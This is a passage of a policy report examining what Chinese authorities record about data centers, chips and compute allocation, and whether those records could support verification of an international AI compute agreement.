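The pollution case bears on all three views. The center received false data because the people in charge of the sensors had reason to tamper with them, which supports the view that the system is patchy. Beijing then used its authority over the provinces to get better information, which supports the idea of a head start. But this remedy also gives the central government more power, and no domestic inspector can protect other states if that government decides to cheat.

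### From what the state knows to what others can know

Even if Chinese officials had a perfect list of every AI chip in the country, other governments would be no better informed unless China was willing to share the list and they had a way to check it. If they could not check it, they would not know whether it was accurate.

Harack and colleagues start from this gap, noting that states cannot reliably get detailed knowledge of each other's computing. Satellites and intelligence services can reveal a country's broad activities, such as its investment in power supply. But other states need that country's cooperation to learn whether particular computations follow the rules.

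Getting a government to share useful verification data is difficult because the data reveal more than whether it is complying. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) considers a hypothetical agreement under which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance. The data needed to check it could show how quickly a country can mobilize its computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which facilities do national security work. Even records of outages and available chips might reveal how reliable its computing base is. A national monitoring platform would hold much the same kind of information, so the better China's system works, the more sensitive information its government would expose by opening it to outsiders.

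Daley thinks both countries might still accept limited monitoring if each wanted warning of the other's progress and neither expected a small lead to last. A country that expected its lead to become permanent would not have that incentive to accept monitoring. By that reasoning, China's willingness depends partly on how far behind it believes it is, and on whether the United States would open its own data centers in return.

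Cryptography might reduce what a state has to reveal. An article in Lawfare describes methods by which one party runs an agreed program on its private data and proves to another that the result is valid, without disclosing the data. China could in principle prove that the chips on its list add up to less than a limit while keeping the list secret. But such a proof applies only to the data that go into it, so someone would still have to check physically that officials listed every chip and that the listed chips exist.

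A proposal published by Uppsala University (2026) combines the two. A global monitoring network would collect data on electricity, semiconductor exports and patterns of cloud use, along with voluntary telemetry, which machines report automatically. Anomalies would trigger inspections without any government having to make an accusation. The proposal includes this because states tend not to request challenge inspections when the suspected violator has a powerful protector. That problem would be at least as bad if the suspect were China or the United States. China's network might be able to supply some of the telemetry, but the Chinese state would then control both the machines and the channel through which others learned about them.

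The two conditions also interfere with each other. Daley describes a cycle in which a state that fears spying restricts access, which leaves other states uncertain and makes them demand more access. No technical standard determines how much access is enough. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a comprehensive nuclear test ban, and the United States asked for seven. Each number was a political judgment about how much doubt to accept. The talks produced no comprehensive ban, and the treaty signed later that year did not cover underground tests, which were the hardest to verify.

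Those who find the network too patchy doubt that the Chinese state knows what compute it has, while those who see it as an instrument of domestic control mainly doubt that the state would share what it knows honestly. The case for a head start is sound only in that a state with a good register, and the willingness to share it, can declare its compute sooner, which leaves open whether anyone should believe the declaration.

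### Where the views part on the facts

The views imply different answers to seven factual questions, but the same answer can support more than one view. For example, strong state control would help officials both complete a register and falsify it.

| Question | Answer that favors a head start | Answer that favors another view |
|---|---|---|
| What do authorities record about data centers? | Chips, owners and locations at each site | Mostly racks and total capacity (too patchy) |
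| How far does the state decide who gets compute? | It can direct private operators as well as state-owned ones | Private owners decide for themselves (too patchy) |
| Could scheduling platforms show what chips are used for? | Their logs link particular jobs to particular chips | They show little beyond load (too patchy) |
| How much AI compute lies outside the network? | A small remainder that officials can locate | Large private or military clusters (too patchy, or domestic control if the state knows about them) |
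| Who may see the data? | Officials could lawfully share site-level records | Secrecy rules keep them inside the state (domestic control) |
| How has China behaved under weapons treaties? | It has filed usable declarations and admitted inspectors | It has withheld information or limited access (domestic control) |
| How does China compare with the United States? | Chinese officials know more about their country's compute than American officials do about theirs | Outsiders can learn more about American compute than about Chinese compute (domestic control) |

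## What Chinese authorities already record about data centers

Chinese authorities can already learn where the larger data centers are, who runs them and how much electricity they use. In 2025 they also asked operators how many chips they had. They do not appear to collect chips' serial numbers nationally, or details of what customers run on the chips.

No single register holds all of this. Companies report through at least six channels, which different agencies set up for different purposes:

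| Channel | Who reports | Smallest site covered | How often | Consequence of a false report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIIT register | Data center operators | Above 100 standard racks | Yearly | None stated in Shanghai's notices |
| 2025 census | Telecom, data center and cloud companies | No minimum stated | Once, for March 31, 2025 | Accountability promised, no penalty named |
| Automated monitoring | Provinces and key compute companies | No minimum stated | Automatic | None stated |
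| Compute identifiers | Suppliers of public compute | No minimum stated | On joining | None stated |
| Energy inspections | Large users of electricity | Above 800 standard racks in Shanghai | Yearly | Action under energy law |
| NDA statistical survey | Central state companies, national laboratories, data companies | Depends on type of body and revenue | Yearly | Breach of the Statistics Law |

### The annual register

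MIIT's register covers every data center above 100 standard racks, or 250 kilowatts of equipment power. Shanghai's economy and informatization commission (上海市经济和信息化委员会) relayed the ministry's instruction in *上海市经济信息化委关于开展 2024 年本市算力资源摸底工作的通知* (2025). The notice, dated January 6, gave companies until January 13 to enter each center in the China Computing Power Platform's registration system and update its details.

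A year earlier, the Shanghai commission (2024) had collected the same survey by email and stamped paper. It used separate forms for data centers in use, under construction and planned, and for "edge" centers, which are small sites close to users. A glossary from Beijing's city government defines an edge center as having at most 100 standard racks, so most of these sites are probably unregistered.

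Both notices apply only to Shanghai, but each cites a national instruction from MIIT. Other provinces presumably received the same one. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the ministry, has led work on the platform since 2017. 环球网 (2025), a state-run news site, describes the platform as a single ledger of the country's computing resources.

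### The 2025 census

In spring 2025 the NDRC, MIIT and the NDA jointly ordered a national count of computing power. Neither their notice nor the results appear to be public. The best evidence of what the agencies wanted is Shanghai's local version, *上海市经济和信息化委员会关于开展本市算力摸底工作的通知* (2025), which the city's economy and informatization commission sent to telecom operators, data center companies and cloud providers on April 17.

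The census covered general-purpose and AI computing, but not supercomputing. Companies had to report facilities they had built, were building or planned to build, as of midnight at the end of March 31. The commission wanted:

- basic details of each facility, its investment, and its construction and operation;
- its computing resources and total capacity;
- the number of chips and the share made in China;
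- the number of standard racks and the proportion in use;
- the designed power usage effectiveness (PUE), which is a site's total electricity divided by what its computing equipment uses, and the share of green electricity.

Companies had five days, until April 22, to deliver two stamped paper copies and a USB drive. That is enough time for an operator that keeps good inventories, but others may have had to estimate.

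The commission made companies primarily responsible for their own figures, which they could not normally change after submission. It promised a system for tracing errors and holding people to account. It also forbade companies to leak or sell census data to any organization or individual, and said it would deal severely with violations, but did not name a penalty. The ban applies to companies, so it doesn't by itself stop the government from sharing the data. But a company would break the rule if it gave its census return to a foreign inspector without official permission.

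The census is the most useful of the six channels for an agreement because it counts chips. Knowing the domestic share also helps, because other governments could compare the number of foreign chips with exporters' sales records. They would have no such outside source for Chinese-made chips.

The census is already out of date. MIIT's growth figures imply that China had about 790 EFLOPS of AI capacity in June 2025, three months after the census date, compared with 2,592 in September 2026. At least two-thirds of the later total therefore came online after companies had filed their returns.

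### Automated monitoring and compute identifiers

MIIT is addressing outdated surveys with automatic reporting. CCTV News's *工业和信息化部:全面开展算力态势感知自动化监测工作* (2026) reports that in January the ministry ordered automated monitoring of computing resources in all 31 provinces and at key compute companies by the end of the year. Provinces and companies would join in two batches through the China Computing Power Platform. The ministry also ordered a mechanism for checking the quality of the data.

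In 2025, the goal was to connect all 31 provinces by 2028, according to Yicai Global's *First 10 Provinces Connect to China's National Computing Power Platform*. Xinhua reported that all of them had joined by September 2026, much earlier than planned. That covers the provincial half of the order, but a connected provincial platform could still be receiving data from only some of the province's data centers.

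Compute identifiers are more like product codes in an online shop than entries in a chip registry. According to a 2026 notice from the Shanghai commission and the city's telecom regulator, local and industry platforms obtain unique codes from a national node, and the codes let computing resources enter the network and the market. In *面向算力互联网的算力标识符体系设计*, Liu Ruming, Zhang Renlei and colleagues (2026), most of them at CAICT, propose ways to collect and verify the codes, look up the resource behind each one and authenticate identities.

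The published totals also suggest that most identifiers do not refer to AI chips. UDN reported 11.98 million identifiers and 362 EFLOPS for September 2026, or about 0.03 PFLOPS per identifier, which is 3 percent of an H100's performance. Unless the capacity figure omits many identified resources, most identifiers must refer to something smaller, perhaps ordinary servers or rentable slices of a machine. The system also covers only "public" compute under MIIT's 2025 interconnection plan.

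The city of Xiamen goes much further. *厦门市算力调度服务平台统一接口文档* (2025), the technical specification for its scheduling platform, requires computing centers to report every accelerator card with an ID, brand, model, peak speed and the server that contains it. They also name each customer and report how much Chinese and Nvidia computing power it uses, along with hourly load. This shows that a Chinese authority can ask for most of the hardware details in a declaration. But the specification does not require the card ID to be the manufacturer's serial number, so an operator could apparently assign a new ID to the same chip.

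### Energy inspections

Energy inspections are the strictest of these checks, because officials visit sites and examine original records. MIIT's *数据中心能效专项监察工作手册* (2024), a handbook for inspectors, covers large and very large data centers, as well as others that officials supervise as major energy users. It suggests that data centers in the latter group should be ones that use at least 10 million kilowatt-hours a year, or about 1.1 megawatts on average.

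The process has four steps:

1. The company inspects itself and sends a report to the local industry authority.
2. An energy inspection agency checks the report for gaps, inconsistencies and errors in the calculations.
3. Inspectors visit the site. They check the meters, monthly ledgers, original records and bills, and may copy documents or question staff.
4. The company's responsible manager and the inspectors sign the findings. The province then compiles its results for MIIT.

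On MIIT's self-report form, operators give the data center's address, ownership type, floor plan, power supply layout, number of computing devices, and proportions of CPU and GPU servers. They state whether they use the center themselves or rent it out, and choose a broad category of work, with AI training and AI inference as separate options. They also report how much electricity their computing equipment used in each month of the year.

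Those monthly readings could expose hidden machines. Suppose a site declares 8,000 accelerators that draw one kilowatt each, including their share of the servers. Running nonstop, they would use about 5.8 million kilowatt-hours in a month. If the meter shows 8 million, the operator has to account for roughly 3 megawatts of other equipment, enough power for another 3,000 accelerators. A reading of 3 million would be harder to interpret, since some of the declared chips might be idle or missing, and inspectors would have to count them to find out.

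Shanghai's economy and informatization commission checks whether data centers above 800 standard racks, or 2 megawatts, comply with energy limits. Its *上海市经济信息化委关于组织开展 2025 年度工业节能监察工作的通知* (2025) bases the inspections on the national Energy Conservation Law and city rules, and combines paper checks with site visits. Under *上海市经济信息化委关于组织开展 2026 年度工业节能监察工作的通知* (2026), the commission first collects self-reports and then sends inspectors to only some of the sites. It forbids companies to conceal or fabricate data and says it will deal with suspected violations under the law.

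In the 2026 notice, the commission also published the names of 94 facilities above the 800-rack line and the companies responsible for them. A separate inspection list has 17 more computing facilities. The 94 include two buildings of the AI company SenseTime's computing center, part of a Tencent AI computing center, and 28 facilities belonging to the three big state telecom operators. The list has no chip counts or capacities, but a foreign analyst could use it to check whether a Chinese declaration left out a large site in Shanghai.

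For 2026, MIIT told local authorities to extend inspections within two years to, in principle, all companies in a group of industries that includes computing facilities, according to 中国电子报 (2026), an electronics industry newspaper. If they do, China will have sent or collected energy paperwork for far more data centers than the handbook required in 2024.

### Permits and statistical returns

Developers also create records before construction, when they apply for project and energy approvals. The central government's *数据中心绿色低碳发展专项行动计划* (2024) tells officials to give the hub clusters priority for new large data centers. It also says officials should in principle not plan new large data centers in a city where a data center has been running for at least a year and overall rack use is below 50 percent. To apply these rules, officials need to know a project's location and size before anyone installs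 chips. Companies that sell data center or cloud services also need a telecom license, but a company that builds a center only for its own use generally does not.

The NDA also runs a yearly survey under its *全国数据资源统计调查制度* (2025), which the National Bureau of Statistics approved that year. The NDA asks central state-owned companies and data service companies for their total computing capacity and the share of their servers built for AI. National laboratories report owned and rented capacity separately. Responses are due by February 28, and the Statistics Law requires them to be truthful and complete.

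Companies outside the information industry must take part in this survey if they have their own data centers and revenue above 100 million yuan, but their form has no field for computing capacity. A carmaker that trains driving software on its own machines could fill in the form correctly without revealing how many chips it has. The instructions also tell defense companies whose names are secret to enter their public names, so a correct entry could still mislead an outsider about the owner.

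### How the Chinese thresholds compare

At one kilowatt per chip, MIIT's threshold of 100 standard racks equals about 250 H100s. The table converts the thresholds in the treaty proposals and the former American reporting rule the same way.

| Threshold | Standard racks | Power | Approximate H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 6 | 16 kilowatts | 16 |
| Miotti and colleagues | 40 | 100 kilowatts | 100 |
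| **MIIT register** | **100** | **250 kilowatts** | **250** |
| Aguirre | 400 | 1 megawatt | 1,000 |
| **Shanghai energy inspections** | **800** | **2 megawatts** | **2,000** |
| Executive Order 14110 | 40,000 | 100 megawatts | 100,000 |

A complete MIIT register would therefore cover every single-site cluster that Aguirre's proposal targets, but it would miss many clusters covered by the two stricter proposals. Scher and colleagues would ban training above 10^24 operations, which 250 H100s running at half of peak FP16 speed would perform in about three months. An operator just below the Chinese threshold could reach that limit within a year. Aguirre's limit is a thousand times higher, so the 250 H100s would take about 250 years to reach it.

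The conversion is rough and can err in either direction. Many Chinese accelerators do less arithmetic per kilowatt than an H100, so 250 kilowatts of them would provide less computing power. The register also counts each center separately. A company could put 240 H100s in each of ten buildings and link them, and none of the ten would have to register. The draft by Scher and colleagues closes this loophole by treating chips connected by fast enough links as one cluster.

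Some sites could also go unregistered because their operators misunderstand the unit. A standard rack is a measure of power, and one server with eight H100s uses about as much as three standard racks. An operator with 60 cabinets of 10 kilowatts each has 240 standard racks and should register. If it counted cabinets instead, it would wrongly conclude that it was exempt.

### From Chinese forms to a declaration

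China's records match some parts of a declaration much better than others. The middle column shows what national agencies collect, and the right column shows Xiamen's extra fields.

| Item in a declaration | In national records | What exists, and what is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Sites | Present above 100 standard racks | Energy forms add an address and a floor plan. Smaller sites are largely missing |
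| Owners | Present | Forms name the reporting company, which may be a little-known subsidiary |
| Users | Mostly absent | Operators say whether they rent out capacity. Xiamen collects customers' names |
| Chip counts | Partly present | The 2025 census asked for them, but it is out of date |
| Chip types | Partly present | The census split chips into domestic and foreign. Xiamen collects the model of each card |
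| Serial numbers | Absent | Xiamen's card IDs may not come from the manufacturer |
| Chain of custody | Absent | None of the channels follows a chip from factory or port to data center, resale or scrap |
| Network links | Absent | The listed fields do not include connection speeds between chips |
| Power | Present | Inspected sites report monthly electricity use |
| Large workloads | Absent | Energy forms have only broad categories such as "AI training" |

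China could fairly easily fill the gaps in its records of chip types, because operators know which models they bought and Xiamen has already written the data format. Serial numbers would take longer because someone would have to collect them from several million chips, but most of the work is clerical.

Chain of custody is harder to establish. Customs officers, manufacturers, resellers and data centers would all have to use the same identifiers, and the records would have to begin before a chip reached its first site. Companies that bought smuggled Nvidia chips would have a strong reason to hide where the chips came from. Without custody records, inspectors could count 8,000 chips in a building but could not tell whether the owner had bought 10,000 and sent the rest elsewhere.

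### How reliable the figures are

Most of the figures originally come from companies' own reports. Energy inspectors can check electricity use against meters and bills, but the handbook does not require them to open servers and count accelerators. Electricity use is therefore the best-checked figure, although an AI compute agreement would mostly concern chips.

Electricity and rack totals are also poor indicators of AI capacity. China had 13.73 million standard racks in use at the end of 2025, according to Xinhua's *报告指出：我国智能算力规模位居全球第二* (2026), which cites an NDA report. Those racks have about 34 gigawatts of equipment power. The same report puts AI capacity at 1,590 EFLOPS. H100s could supply that with roughly 1.6 gigawatts. Slower chips would need more power, but most racks must still contain ordinary computing equipment.

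Local governments have reasons to make the numbers look good. In *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告（2025年）*, CAICT (2025) found large differences in how heavily AI data centers are used, and singled out those built by local governments or state investment companies as needing to deliver more value. Officials who paid for a half-empty center have little reason to draw attention to it. Definitions can help them. Xiamen's specification has one field for a center's GPU "usage rate" that really measures the share of capacity leased to customers. A center that has rented out half its chips reports 50 percent even if the customers leave them switched off. (The hourly load data are separate.)

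Double counting is another risk. The 2025 census went to telecom operators, data center companies and cloud providers. If a cloud provider owns servers in a telecom operator's building, both might report them unless the form's instructions specify which one should. Adding up capacity by corporate group would also require knowing which subsidiaries belong together. On Shanghai's 2026 list, for example, six facilities named after GDS, a large private data center operator, are listed under five different companies. Chip-level identifiers would be needed to be sure of removing duplicates.

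China's reported AI computing capacity grew more than eightfold in eight months, which construction alone can't explain. A 2025 commentary on Huanqiu put it at 90 EFLOPS at the end of 2024. In August 2025, NDA head Liu Liehong put it at 780 EFLOPS, according to Xinhua's *China's intelligent computing capacity ranks second globally* (2025). A switch from reporting in FP32 to FP16 would explain most of the increase, and the 780 figure fits MIIT's later FP16 series.

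Even after the switch, the figures show a smaller unexplained jump in late 2025. MIIT's growth rates imply about 1,050 EFLOPS in September 2025, while the NDA reported 1,590 for the end of December. That increase of 540 in one quarter compares with an average of only about 300 per quarter in the first half of 2026. Operators may have rushed to finish projects before the end of the year. The two agencies may also count different things, or year-end surveys may include machines that quarterly figures omit.

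Officials admit that the inventory has been a problem, and Xinhua still listed it as one in September 2026, more than a year after the census. In its account of the new monitoring system, Xinhua says that the national total "can" now be established, but not that anyone has established it. China could probably use existing records to list large sites and their electricity use. It would need a new count of chips, and foreign inspectors would have to be present from the start for other governments to rely on that count.

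## How far the state decides who gets computing power

The claim that China allocates compute centrally can mean that the state chooses where companies build data centers, pays for and owns the data centers, steers which chips companies buy, or decides who uses the computing power. Chinese authorities have each of these powers to some degree. They have the most control over locations and publicly funded projects, and the least over the big technology companies' own clusters. The power to decide who uses compute matters a great deal for an agreement, because a government that assigned compute to each customer would already have the list of users that a full declaration requires.

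### Where companies build

Officials can block a data center by refusing its project or energy approval, and in 2025 they became stricter. Citing Reuters, Tom's Hardware's *China is developing nation-spanning network to sell surplus data center compute power* describes tougher reviews by the NDRC, a ban on small computing facilities funded by local authorities, and demands for purchase contracts and minimum utilization. Over 18 months, developers and local governments scrapped more than 100 projects, compared with 11 in 2023, although weak demand may explain many cancellations. New data centers in the hubs must also get more than 80 percent of their electricity from green sources. According to Dagong Credit, a Chinese rating agency, this used to be only a goal.

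Local officials have found ways around the national limits. *警惕算力招商内卷* (2026), an article in Xinhua's magazine Liaowang, describes two. Some local governments have a private company build a computing center and help recruit other businesses to the area. In other places, a state-owned company buys servers without building a center, which avoids "window guidance", the informal instructions that Chinese regulators use to discourage a practice without banning it.

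For private companies, cheap power matters at least as much as official plans. Global Times' *Inside China's 'unlikely' AI computing hub* (2026) reports that Inner Mongolia, with its cheap electricity, nearly quadrupled its capacity in under two years, to 363 EFLOPS in August 2026. But four years after East Data West Computing began, most AI compute is still near the customers. Eastern provinces had 55.9 percent of China's AI capacity at the end of June 2026, and western ones 32.6 percent, according to Yicai's editorial *以市场化机制解决算力供给结构性矛盾* (2026). Some of the eastern capacity is in hubs that the government designated, so the split doesn't mean that siting policy has failed.

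### Who pays for the centers and owns them

Government procurement records that Reuters reviewed show $3.4 billion (about 24 billion yuan) of state spending on data centers in 2024. Tencent alone spent 79.2 billion yuan on capital investments in 2025, according to China Securities Journal's *算力网系统远比想象复杂* (2026). The comparison is rough, because Tencent's figure covers more than data centers and the procurement records may omit much of what the state telecom operators build.

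Local governments also invest through funds. 廉 (2026) describes a 3 billion yuan fund for computing and related industries in Hohhot, the capital of Inner Mongolia. 张 and 徐 (2026) report that Jiujiang, in Jiangxi province, has a 2 billion yuan fund that has already paid out 1.085 billion, mainly for power and computing infrastructure. Other plans rely on companies for construction. Chongqing's *重庆市建设新型能源算力枢纽实施方案* (2026) sets a target of 100 EFLOPS of schedulable AI compute by 2027, but invites companies to help build a linked base in Xinjiang "in a market-based way".

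A local government that owns a computing center can decide whom the center serves and at what price. A manager at one local state company told Liaowang that the company's center existed largely to help the government attract businesses, and that private operators had been unwilling to offer compute as cheaply as officials wanted. The center covered its running costs but not the depreciation of its hardware. In this case, a local government competing with others for companies allocated the compute, rather than planners in Beijing.

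### Which chips they buy

Central policy is stricter about chips, at least for centers that take public money. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) describes guidelines that require any data center with government support to use only domestic chips and to replace foreign ones in projects already under way. It also cites reports that Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia cut electricity costs by up to half for large facilities that use domestic chips.

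Private companies have more choice, but supply limits what they can buy. Tencent's capital spending rose only 3 percent in 2025, below its target, and its president, Liu Chiping, blamed a shortage of graphics chips. American export controls are one cause of such shortages, so the US government also influences which Chinese companies get advanced compute.

Subsidies for users have looser chip requirements than the rule for data centers. The 2026 voucher notice from Shanghai's economy and informatization commission (上海市经济和信息化委员会) does not require domestic chips, and its sample claim forms list Nvidia's A100, A800 and H100 alongside Huawei's Ascend 910B. The two policies may be compatible, since the guidelines Tao describes cover data centers, while vouchers go to customers. But if local governments move their money from builders to users, as some Chinese commentators recommend, the state will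 lose some of its influence over which chips are used unless it attaches the same condition to vouchers.

### How a compute voucher works

A compute voucher usually works as a partial refund. The details vary by city and province, but a typical scheme has five steps:

1. **Issue.** A local government sets a budget, a percentage of the bill it will cover and a maximum per user. Hohhot sets aside 50 million yuan a year.
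2. **Eligibility.** The applicant must operate locally and usually work in a favored field. In Hubei, the main users are in chip design, health care, technological innovation and animation, according to a provincial data official whom UDN quotes.
3. **Contract.** The applicant rents compute from a qualified provider with which it has no ownership or management ties. Jiangxi province requires both sides to register on its scheduling platform.
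4. **Proof of use.** After using the compute, the applicant submits the contract, invoices, bank receipts and the provider's statement of what it delivered.
5. **Reimbursement.** Officials review the claim, sometimes with outside experts and an auditor. They publish the names of successful applicants and then pay them.

The table compares four schemes. Its sources are the Shanghai notice, Beijing's *算力券政策申报说明* (2026), Beijing E-Town's *经开区2026年上半年“算力券”办事指南* (2026) and Jiangxi's *江西省算力券（数据券）管理办法* (2026). E-Town is an industrial development zone in Beijing. The figure for Shanghai's budget comes from GMT8 Press' *Every year, Shanghai allocates 1 billion RMB worth of computing power vouchers* (2026).

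| Scheme | Yearly budget | Share of rent covered | Maximum per user | Condition on chips | Claim through a public compute platform |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shanghai | 1 billion yuan | Not fixed in the notice | Not fixed in the notice | None | Optional |
| Beijing (city) | Not fixed in the rules | Up to 10–50%, by type of project | 0.3–30 million yuan | Excludes equipment that national agencies advise against | Not required |
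| Beijing E-Town | 100 million yuan | Up to 30% | 20 million yuan | None | Not required |
| Jiangxi | Set each year | Up to 20% | 1 million yuan | None | Required |

None of the four requires domestic chips, although Beijing's exclusion could have a similar effect if national agencies advised against a foreign model. Only Jiangxi requires every claimant to use a public compute platform.

Beijing favors certain work through its subsidy rates. A new type of research institute that the city supports can recover as much as half of what it spends on renting compute, up to 30 million yuan, for projects on subjects such as robotics, AI for science and AI agents. A company that has just registered a new model can recover at most 10 percent, up to 300,000 yuan. Officials therefore influence which projects can afford compute, but the applicant still chooses the provider and decides what to run.

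MIIT uses similarly indirect methods in its program for small and medium-sized firms. GMT8 Press' *The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology promotes inclusive computing power* (2026) reports that the ministry wants a low-cost computing service for these firms largely in place by the end of 2028. The ministry encourages providers to set up dedicated pools of compute for them, as well as "computing power banks" where firms can deposit unused capacity. There is no stated requirement for large companies to give up chips.

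### What one claim leaves on record

Suppose a company in E-Town rents 128 accelerators for 90 days at an assumed price of 150 yuan per chip per day. The rent comes to 1.73 million yuan, and the provider charges another 200,000 for storage and networking. E-Town subsidizes only the rent, so at the full 30 percent rate the company gets back about 518,000 yuan and pays the remaining 1.41 million itself.

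The file identifies the user, the provider, the amount, the dates and the work the company claims to have done. In Shanghai, it would also include the city's form, which lists the chip model, the number of chips, the size of the AI model, the amount of training data, and each job's start and end times to the second. Applicants who claim for themselves must bring the original log files so that reviewers can check entries on the spot.

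These details would let an inspector compare the computing a model needed with what its chips could have done. One entry in Shanghai's sample form describes a model with 9 billion parameters, trained on 25 billion tokens (small pieces of text) with 56 A800 chips for 27.2 days. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter per token, so this model would need about 1.35 × 10^21. At peak speed, the chips could have performed 4.1 × 10^22, about 30 times as many. The entry is only an illustration, so the gap is not evidence of cheating, but in a real claim it would give an inspector good reason to ask what else the chips had been doing.

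The file does not include serial numbers, the address of the data center or a count of the provider's other chips. It also covers only rented compute, because all four schemes exclude deals between related companies. A technology company that trains a model on its own cluster can't claim a voucher and leaves no such record. Auditors look for claimants who exaggerate their use to get more money, but the main worry under an agreement would be unreported use.

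### How much spending vouchers can reach

Published subsidy budgets are small compared with the industry's spending. Tom's Hardware's *China subsidizes AI computing for small domestic companies* puts Chengdu's vouchers at 100 million yuan and Shandong's at 30 million. A draft scheme in Langfang, near Beijing, would provide up to 10 million yuan a year, according to SMM's *Langfang NDRC solicited public comments on September 4* (2026). With Shanghai, E-Town and Hohhot included, the total is about 1.29 billion yuan, less than 2 percent of Tencent's capital spending in 2025.

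At an average refund of 30 percent, 1.29 billion yuan would support about 4.3 billion yuan of rentals. Guo Mingjun forecasts 4 trillion yuan in new computing investment over five years, an average of 800 billion a year, so those rentals would equal about 0.5 percent of a year's investment. If including the schemes missing from this list made the total five times larger, the share would still be under 3 percent. This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, because rent and investment are different kinds of spending and the budgets come from different years.

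Some of the money goes unspent. Liaowang found that officials in one manufacturing city in the Yangtze River Delta copied their neighbors' vouchers despite low local demand and couldn't give them all away. Lianhe Zaobao's *中国官媒：扶持人工智能须告别粗放比拼* (2026) relays a warning in the Party newspaper Economic Daily that some local AI subsidies have low payout rates, leaving funds idle.

### Idle centers and the case for the market

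Many local governments built computing capacity before they knew who would use it. *算力供给要避免“一哄而上”* (November 25, 2026), an article in the Central Party School's newspaper, Study Times, criticized the rush. Leading internet companies had bought advanced chips and were running them at full capacity. Local government investment companies had bought low- and mid-range chips that could not keep up with large models, and moving commercial software onto them was expensive and difficult. The article warned that local state companies could face lasting debt problems and even create financial risks if such computing centers fail to find paying customers.

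The official utilization figures appear to conflict because some measure racks and others measure chips. According to Yicai, MIIT's figure of 71.4 percent is rack occupancy, the share of racks with equipment in them. Economic Daily's *“算力荒”“算力躺”并存怎么破* (2026) reports that only 36.8 percent of AI compute is in use, but does not explain how this was calculated. Rack occupancy also varies by province. CAICT found that only seven provinces exceed 75 percent, according to 聯合新聞網's *大陸各地算力需求旺 僅七省上架率超75%* (2026).

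Chips can sit idle for lack of expertise as well as lack of customers. Economic Daily describes a center whose staff did not know its software well. Utilization rose above 80 percent after the chip supplier's engineers came to work on site. Under an agreement, verifiers would need to watch idle capacity too, because an operator could use spare chips for an undeclared run without taking compute away from any customer.

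Yicai blames local governments' incentives. Officials expect tax revenue and economic growth from data centers, so they treat them as safe infrastructure even though chips and demand change quickly. People's Daily commentator Meng Fanzhe offers a partial defense in *谋算力也应提效能* (2026), arguing that some spare capacity leaves room for growth. This is a reasonable case for building early, but a weaker one for buying chips that customers can't easily use.

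Officially, markets are supposed to decide who gets computing power. Study Times calls for the market to play the "decisive role" in allocating resources. But this is a standard Party formula, and Study Times calls for stronger macroeconomic control in the same sentence, so the statement by itself is not good evidence of what officials do. The idle centers are better evidence, since they show that local officials can pay for compute without being able to make companies use it.

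### Whether "centralized allocation" is a fair description

The Chinese state plans computing hubs and, on paper, chooses the chips at state-supported centers, but it does not assign compute to most users. Cities compete for AI companies by offering ever larger vouchers, which they would have no reason to do if Beijing assigned the machines. Big technology companies run their own clusters, and others rent from providers they choose. Fang Lei, who heads the compute provider DataCanvas, told China Securities Journal that customers should decide how to combine compute from different suppliers, and that the state's infrastructure should serve as a base for that trade.

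The state could gain more control over who gets computing power. Economic Daily has urged officials to bring all existing data centers into a unified scheduling system, and the plan under discussion in June 2026 would have given state telecom operators primary responsibility for running facilities. The government could also use its control over permits, electricity and state-owned operators to redirect compute in an emergency. To prepare a declaration under a compute agreement, it could probably order private companies to name their users and explain their largest jobs. But it would have to collect much of that information from scratch, because voucher files mostly describe customers who rent computing power, and the largest training runs are more likely to run on clusters that companies own.

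## Whether scheduling platforms could show what chips are used for

To place a job, a scheduling platform's operator has to know how many chips the customer needs, of what kind and for how long. Scheduling records could therefore fill the biggest gap in China's registers, which contain almost nothing about workloads. But as far as published documents show, the companies and cities that handle each job keep the detailed records, and national agencies mostly receive figures on capacity and load. A company that trains a model on its own chips doesn't need a scheduling platform, so its work may not appear in these records.

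### The platforms and who runs them

China has four national platforms with similar names and purposes, as well as many local ones.

The NDA's trial monitoring and scheduling platform is at Pengcheng Laboratory, a state research institute in Shenzhen. *How is China Building a National Integrated Computing Power Network?* (People's Daily, 2026) describes a screen there that shows real-time data from all ten clusters and some places outside the hubs. The 20-odd scheduling operators that had joined by late August still run their own systems.

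Besides the China Computing Power Platform, MIIT has the national compute-internet service platform (国家算力互联网服务平台), which issues compute identifiers and helps customers find capacity. On February 6, 2026, the ministry called for regional and industry nodes, which are local platforms connected to the second platform (李 2026).

The fourth is the Ministry of Science and Technology's national supercomputing internet. Its core node in Zhengzhou went into full operation in July 2026 after a trial that began in February, according to Wu (2026).

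| Platform | Responsible body | Main purpose | Latest reported size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring and scheduling test platform | NDA | Monitor capacity and connect scheduling operators | 1,450 EFLOPS monitored, August 2026 |
| China Computing Power Platform | MIIT | Register and monitor data centers | Provincial platforms in all 31 mainland regions, September 2026 |
| Compute-internet service platform | MIIT | Issue identifiers and match customers with suppliers | 362 EFLOPS, September 2026 |
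| National supercomputing internet | Ministry of Science and Technology | Give users access to computing centers | 250,000 GPU cards, July 2026 |
| City platforms, such as Shenzhen's | Local governments and companies | Place jobs for local customers | 17 EFLOPS of AI compute in Shenzhen, 2025 |

The NDA figure comes from 第一财经's *全国一体化算力网加快构建 20余家算力调度主体入驻* (2026), and the Shenzhen figure from CAICT's *智能算力服务研究报告（2026年）*, a report on AI computing services. The sizes can't be added together, because one data center, such as the one in Zhengzhou, can belong to several platforms.

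MIIT's compute-internet platform is growing quickly from a small base. In December 2025 it had 117 EFLOPS from 136 suppliers, according to CAICT's *算力互联网体系架构研究报告（2025年）* (2026), a report on the system's architecture. The same report counts more than 7,000 organizations in China that supply computing power, so only about one in fifty had joined. The platform's capacity tripled in the next nine months.

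Joining a scheduling platform can be voluntary, as it is in Shanghai. On June 3, 2026, the city's data bureau and telecom regulator invited companies to join two local platforms, one for monitoring and scheduling compute and the other for connecting to MIIT's compute internet. The notice, *关于征集第一批算力生态合作伙伴的通知* (2026), requires suppliers to promise to connect their resources, report the type and scale of those resources, and provide a stable service. Only companies that apply to become "ecosystem partners" take on these duties. In return, the city introduces them to customers and may give them subsidies.

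A company that already has enough customers gains little from this offer. Shanghai also applies some pressure, and CAICT's services report describes strict supervision of operational safety as a way to bring data centers into the system. But the notice does not require every data center in the city to report.

### Monitoring capacity and placing jobs

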